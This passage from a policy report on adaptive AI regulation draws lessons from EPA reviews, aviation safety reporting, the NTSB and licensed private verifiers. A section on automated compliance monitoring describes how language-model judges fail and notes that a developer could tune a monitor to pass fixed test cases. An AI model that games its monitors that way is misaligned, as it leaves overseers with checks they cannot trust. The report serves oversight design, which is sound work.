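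| Safety frameworks | The developer's own tests | The developer; others get summaries | The developer; California's Attorney General can sue | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a change | Nothing | The developer |

### What the cases share

When someone approves or assesses a system, the evidence usually covers one version of it in one setting. This is true of American medical devices, European hiring tools and Utah's prescribing software. The evidence becomes less useful when the company updates the system, or when the setting changes but the system doesn't, as happened with Mia.

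Several reporting rules apply only when a failure causes harm or comes close to it. NHTSA's order covers crashes, and most of California's categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage. In a hypothetical case, suppose a fault produces 10 failures a week and one failure in 200 causes a reportable injury. The first report would come after about 200 failures, which would take 20 weeks on average.

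Checks on repairs are weak almost everywhere. The EU sets a deadline for correcting a hiring tool but none for showing that the correction worked. Bank examiners verify repairs, but they may close a finding before the loans made using the repaired model are old enough to judge.

Institutions usually revise rules slowly, but some of these acted quickly when they wanted to reduce or postpone a duty. NHTSA's lighter crash reporting took effect within two months of signature, and the EU postponed its high-risk requirements in about eight months. Neither change was based on measurements of how well AI systems were performing. So the problem is partly speed and partly that no one is required to revise a rule when monitoring shows it is wrong.

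### What explains the differences

Banks are the easiest to supervise because examiners can ask for records at any time and a bank's own accounts show which borrowers defaulted. The maker of a lung-scan program has to get data on patient outcomes from hospitals. A retailer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, so there are no such data for an examiner to obtain. In such cases somebody has to create the evidence, for instance by having people recheck a random sample of decisions.

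Oversight depends on the power to suspend a system as well as on information about it. California could suspend Cruise's permits, while the Austin school district could do little more than ticket Waymo. But having both doesn't guarantee action, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank showed.

### Planning to revise the rule

Planned adaptive regulation means deciding in advance that officials will reconsider a rule and collecting evidence for that decision. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, required both parts when they screened 32 US initiatives to review existing rules. Only five qualified. They excluded more than half early in the screening, either because they couldn't confirm that anyone had carried out the initiatives or because the initiatives had changed nothing of substance. Six of the initiatives excluded at this stage were promises to review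 rules every two, three or five years.

The most developed programme sets limits on air pollution. Since 1980, Congress has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. EPA staff summarise the research, outside scientists check the summary, and policy officials then decide whether to recommend a new limit. For particulates, such as soot and dust, Congress also paid for research to inform the coming reviews.

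EPA also changed what it measured as the science advanced. The agency first limited all airborne particles, then those under 10 micrometres, and later those under 2.5, because studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness. The reviews often ran late, and several began only after a lawsuit and a court order. Even so, by 2010 EPA had revised the particulate standard three times.

NHTSA had a programme that published studies of how past road-safety rules had performed, but when the researchers asked, staff knew of no case in which the agency had used a study to adjust the rule it evaluated. McCray and colleagues call this "learning without changing". They also excluded programmes that changed rules without learning anything, a description that fits the EU's postponement.

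For an AI rule, the legislature would need to write the review into law and let people sue if the review is late. None of the agencies in the study had eagerly promoted such reviews, and outsiders had usually imposed them. Officials were understandably reluctant, partly because budgets were tight and they feared looking inconsistent.

The main cost is research. A scientific panel that updates American nutrition standards lost its core funding in 1995. It then had to find sponsors for each review, and its five-year schedule ended. Nine government agencies paid for a single review of vitamin D and calcium.

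A five-year review cycle might suit the British limit on how many women a breast-screening service recalls, but it would be far too slow for tests of frontier models. These tests need a shorter cycle, or an early review when monitoring at several companies shows the same problem. The people who assess the evidence should also be separate from those who change the rule, as they were in all five programmes. Under California's law, a frontier developer does both jobs for its own safety framework.

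A rule that keeps changing is hard to plan around, especially for a small vendor that has just built its tests around one limit. McCray and colleagues suspect that many companies would prefer a badly designed rule to an unstable one. But a published schedule for revisions is easier to plan for than a sudden revision after a scandal, and rules without a schedule change too. For example, European vendors had prepared for August 2026 when the EU moved the date.

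### Adaptive management in American courts

American agencies that manage forests, rivers and wildlife have tried a similar approach, called adaptive management, since the 1980s. An agency sets a goal, predicts what an action will do, monitors the result and adjusts. *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (Ruhl and Fischman, 2010) examined how judges responded.

A search in May 2010 found 120 federal court decisions containing the phrase "adaptive management", most of which mentioned it only in passing. Thirty-one ruled on whether an agency's use of adaptive management was legal, and the government lost more than half of those.

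That is a poor record, since courts usually defer to agencies, but some of the losses had causes other than adaptive management. In one case, the court accepted the adaptive part of a forest plan but rejected the plan for breaking environmental-review law. People who challenge land-management decisions also tend to do fairly well in general. In a separate study that Ruhl and Fischman cite, the Forest Service won only 57.6% of 729 such cases.

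Judges mostly liked the idea of adaptive management but disliked how agencies carried it out. Agencies were short of money and often practised what Ruhl and Fischman call "a/m-lite", in which they promised to monitor results and respond without specifying how. The vaguest plans were the most likely to fail in court. Plans for large areas did better, partly because they left room for trade-offs and for comparing different treatments. Even with good monitoring, an agency had to show that its plan would meet legal standards.

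EDF (2018), an Environmental Defense Fund memorandum, similarly found that courts tended to uphold plans that specified how the agency would monitor and which results would require it to consider particular actions.

Ruhl and Fischman compare an ordinary agency decision to flipping a switch and adaptive management to turning a dial. A court can review the evidence for a single decision, but if an agency adjusts its policy every month, people who want to object may not know which version to challenge. An agency that keeps retraining the model behind a benefits programme would create the same difficulty.

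These cases concern the environment, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. Still, they suggest how to write a rule that approves a range of updates, like the one proposed earlier for home care. If the rule says only that "the department will monitor the formula and adjust it as appropriate", a judge has nothing to check. A better version would say that if recipients win more than 30% of their appeals in any quarter, the department must suspend all cuts until it has rechecked the formula. Writing such a clause costs little, but the agency must pay for monitoring as long as the rule lasts.

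Some critics think the whole approach is dangerous. Houck (2010), in *Nature or Nuture*, describes the legal scholar Bruce Pardy's view that adaptive management without legal constraints "becomes anything one wants it to be". Experience with safety frameworks supports that worry, since Anthropic used an ordinary revision of its own policy to drop its commitment to pause. The best protection is a minimum standard in the statute that no adjustment may breach. Craig and Ruhl (2014) would go further and change administrative law to make room for adaptive management. That might help agencies facing constant lawsuits, but it would need new legislation, whereas an agency can write specific triggers into its next rule.

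### Getting people to report mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain because its crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning everyone else. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976, to this crash.

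Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send their reports to NASA instead of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA's analysts pass on information about crimes and accidents. They remove names from other reports and return the identifying slip to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what the reporter gets in return. The FAA won't ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation but will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided that:

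- the violation was unintentional and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it

NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has issued over 8,150 alerts since 1976. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. The reports also contributed to rules such as the 1981 ban on non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical stages of flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

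A version of this reporting system for AI would need a regulation limiting how officials may use the reports, and a receiving agency that doesn't punish anyone. Filing reports would also take people's time. PolicyRisk's *Pilots' safety whispers get NASA form refresh* gives NASA's estimate of 50,000 unpaid hours a year, at half an hour a report, though that total includes railway reports.

Careless people could report their mistakes to escape punishment. Aviation limits this risk by excluding deliberate violations and repeat offenders from protection. The same conditions would work for a nurse who overlooked an AI's error or an engineer who left a test environment open. They fit companies less well, because a decision to restart a dangerous test is rarely a simple mistake. A reporting system for AI should therefore protect individual staff first.

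### When nobody adds up the reports

Aviation also shows how reports can pile up without anyone acting on them. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that several reporting systems had contained warnings, including one with 85 pilot reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport in less than five years.

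Automatic tracking showed a much larger problem. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and aeroplanes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, according to FlightGlobal, or about 390 times a month. The tracking system also generated 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision.

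The reviewers mostly checked whether someone had broken a rule. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, they largely considered events one at a time, while staff feared retaliation and managers often discouraged reports that made their facility look bad. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to review the available data as part of the probable cause.

This was a failure of one of the best systems available. McCray and colleagues had counted aviation safety among their five examples of planned adaptation, and Oye (2016) had listed it among exemplary cases in *Lessons of the Past*.

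GovAI and LawAI both want to require frontier developers to report near misses. The Washington collision suggests that this requirement will help only if someone counts similar events across companies and must respond when the count passes a set level. Checking each report for a breach of the law would repeat the FAA's mistake.

### Keeping a repair under review

The NTSB also offers a way to strengthen weak checks on repairs. It can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, but it records whether each one is still open. In March 2025 it asked the FAA to close part of a helicopter route near the airport whenever certain runways were in use. The FAA removed that part of the route from its charts altogether, and the NTSB marked the recommendation closed. It left a second recommendation open because the FAA hadn't finished designing a replacement route.

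McCray and colleagues cite a congressional report finding that authorities had implemented over 80% of the NTSB's more than 10,000 recommendations. That figure measures adoption, not how many of the changes worked. For AI, the reviewing body should close a case only after seeing results. For example, the body could have kept the Waymo case open after the company's software update until the cars passed fewer of the stopped school buses they met.

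Such a body needs to be independent of the regulator and to have a legal right to see company records. The NTSB became fully independent in 1975, after critics accused the FAA and others of resisting the board's advice about faulty cargo doors. The NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission* requests $145 million to fund 445 full-time posts, or about $326,000 per post.

A company could fairly complain that an open case harms its reputation long after it has fixed the fault. The reviewing body should therefore say at the start which result will close the case. It should also publish urgent advice before its full investigation ends, as the NTSB did six weeks after the collision.

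### Licensing private overseers

Regulators have too few specialists to examine every important AI system. Under one proposal, the government would set safety goals and license private organisations to check whether AI systems meet them. The nonprofit Fathom promotes this idea and calls the checkers independent verification organisations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that this would separate the company building the system, the organisation testing it and the government setting the standard.

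Legislators have taken up the idea in several forms:

| Place | What the measure does |
|---|---|
| Connecticut | Creates a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom |
| Virginia | Orders a study of whether a framework is feasible |
| California | Sets up a verification framework, in a bill the legislature passed |
| US Congress | Would have large frontier developers hire licensed verifiers, in a discussion draft |

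The Virginia measure is the General Assembly's *SB 384* (2026). ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes the Californian one, and DLA Piper summarises the federal draft. Illinois has no licensing scheme, but its audit law requires auditors to be independent and experienced and gives them access to the materials they need.

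The state would need a law that creates licences, guarantees access and lets the regulator withdraw a licence. Developers would pay most of the cost. In Fathom's model they would volunteer, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that they would receive some protection from liability in exchange. The companies that most need checking may be the least likely to volunteer, so a voluntary scheme is better suited to trying out the method than to controlling the worst risks. The liability protection may also make it harder for an injured person to win compensation if the verifier misses a fault.

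In *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025) support a private market for audits, but they acknowledge that it doesn't exist yet and warn of "audit and process theater". Like the Illinois auditors, a verifier would depend on developers for its income, and developers have a reason to choose the most lenient one. Carvão and colleagues' model would include continuing evaluation of the auditors.

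The regulator could go further by assigning verifiers to companies and rechecking some of the verifiers' work. Suppose one in ten of a lax verifier's approvals is wrong. If the regulator re-examined 20 of them at random and could recognise every unsafe system, it would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake. This could work for hiring tools, which many vendors sell. But there are so few frontier developers that a verifier might not issue 20 approvals in several years, so the regulator would have to attend some of the tests of frontier systems itself.

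Governments should also compare using private overseers with hiring more staff. At the NTSB's average cost per post, doubling the 36-person unit that evaluates advanced models for the EU's AI Office would cost about $12 million a year. AI specialists may cost more, and they need expensive computing, but the sum is small compared with the revenue of the companies they supervise. Private overseers make more sense if a government can't recruit these specialists at public salaries, though it would still need some to judge whether the overseers are any good.

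### Automated compliance monitoring

Software can check far more outputs than people can. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga, in *Agile AI governance*, want continuous monitoring to replace periodic audits. (Banifatemi works for Cognizant, whose monitoring product the article gives as an example.) How well this works in practice depends on whether the monitor can recognise a violation.

In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested a system in which small language models score another model's answers against legal and technical requirements, including the EU AI Act and data-protection law. Each requirement has its own minimum score, so a high score for accessibility can't make up for a low one for privacy. If the small models disagree too much, the system is designed to send the question to a person.

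Dussert tested four judges on 49 cases that already had agreed answers. The best judge matched those answers 69.1% of the time and the worst 51.5%. The checklist used yes-or-no questions, so tossing a coin would have matched about half. Changing the order of the questions cut one judge's agreement by up to 25 percentage points. These were small models that ran on a laptop, and larger ones may do much better. But the AI graders of medical notes described earlier also performed poorly, so nobody should assume a judge works until it has been tested on the task at hand.

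Sending the judges' disagreements to people is sensible, though Dussert has not yet tested how well this works. This method can't catch an error that all the judges share. Shared errors are more likely if the judges come from the same model family, and Dussert cites research in which AI evaluators favoured job applications written by a related model.

Even an accurate monitor can produce too many false alarms. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers a day and 100 break a rule. A monitor that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers would raise 585 alarms:

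$$0.9 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 9{,}900 = 90 + 495 = 585$$

About 85% of the alarms would be false. The rate is similar in air traffic control, where research cited by Homendy estimates that 81–87% of collision alerts are a nuisance. In the half hour before the Washington collision, alerts sounded in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. People who hear frequent false alarms can learn to respond slowly to real ones.

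Somebody therefore has to check the monitor as well as its alarms. Staff could secretly add 50 known violations to the normal traffic each month. A monitor that catches 90% of violations should find about 45 of them, give or take two or three, so finding only 35 would be strong evidence that it had got worse. An outside team should write the test cases and change them often, because otherwise the developer could tune the monitor to pass. People also need to read a random sample of unflagged answers, because the test cases cover only the kinds of violation that their writers thought of.

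Running the monitor may be cheap, but experts have to label cases and review alarms. Regulators would need legal access to the logs, as well as rules to protect the people whose data the logs contain. Companies will reasonably object to a fine based on a score that changes with the order of the questions. An alarm should therefore start an inquiry, and a person should use the record to establish that a violation occurred before anyone imposes a penalty.

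### Acting before a full rule is ready

An authority that finds a dangerous fault may not be able to wait for a permanent rule. It can issue a temporary order, or the legislature can prepare for such cases by giving rules an expiry date or letting an agency write the details. These tools differ most in what happens if officials do nothing further.

| Tool | What the law must provide | Main cost | If nobody acts |
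|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary order | A defined emergency and a prompt hearing | Loss of the service | The order lapses |
| Expiry date | An end date and a procedure for renewal | Staff time for each renewal | The rule or permission ends |
| Delegated rulemaking | An aim and limits on the agency's power | Months of drafting and comments | The old rule stays |

After the Washington collision, the FAA restricted the airspace immediately and took about six weeks to remove the dangerous section of the helicopter route from its charts. The temporary restriction protected people while officials worked out a lasting change.

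The loop-time example at the start of the report shows how many errors such an order can prevent. Staff needed 10 weeks to detect the fault, and review and rollout took another 15. An order sending cases back to the old process after week 10 would have prevented 450 of the 750 extra errors, provided the old process was still available and got only 5% of cases wrong. It would not have prevented the first 300, which occurred before anyone knew about the fault.

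An order based on early evidence can shut down a product that turns out to be sound, as the sepsis alerts in Michigan may have been. A quick hearing, a narrow restriction and an automatic end date would limit the damage to the company. The legislature also has to define the emergency carefully. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on frontier developers, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". That wording doesn't specify how likely or how near the catastrophe must be.

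Expiry dates force officials to look at a rule again, which many promised reviews failed to do. Wiles explains in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that US law already requires a review of most federal data collections at least every three years. Aviation's reporting system is subject to these reviews. When NASA asked for comments during one such review, some people worried about cuts, although officials described the review as routine.

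The main weakness of expiry dates is that a useful protection can disappear because officials are busy or companies lobby against renewal. But when a Utah pilot's term ends, the ordinary prescribing rules return, so inaction is safe, whereas if NHTSA's crash-reporting order ended without a replacement, the reports would stop. Expiry dates therefore suit permissions and exemptions better than protections, which should stay in force until officials replace them.

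The expiry date must also leave enough time to gather evidence. In the loop-time example, detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 6% would take a year and a half, so a one-year permission would expire before anyone could confirm the rise.

Delegated rulemaking is slower but can fix a fault for every company at once. Congress told EPA to protect health and left the particulate limit to the agency, so EPA could shift the limit from larger to smaller particles without a new statute. New York's agency will have similar freedom over the details of incident reports.

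Delegation moves decisions away from elected politicians, and large companies can afford to comment on every draft while patients and benefit recipients usually can't. Public comments and judicial review only partly address these problems. Legislators could also pay for independent experts to represent patients and benefit recipients. They could let the agency tighten a limit temporarily in an emergency but require a full round of comments before it loosens one. Companies would call that one-sided, with some justification, because an outdated limit can keep a better system from the people who need it. A deadline for the agency to decide on requests to loosen a limit would address much of that complaint.
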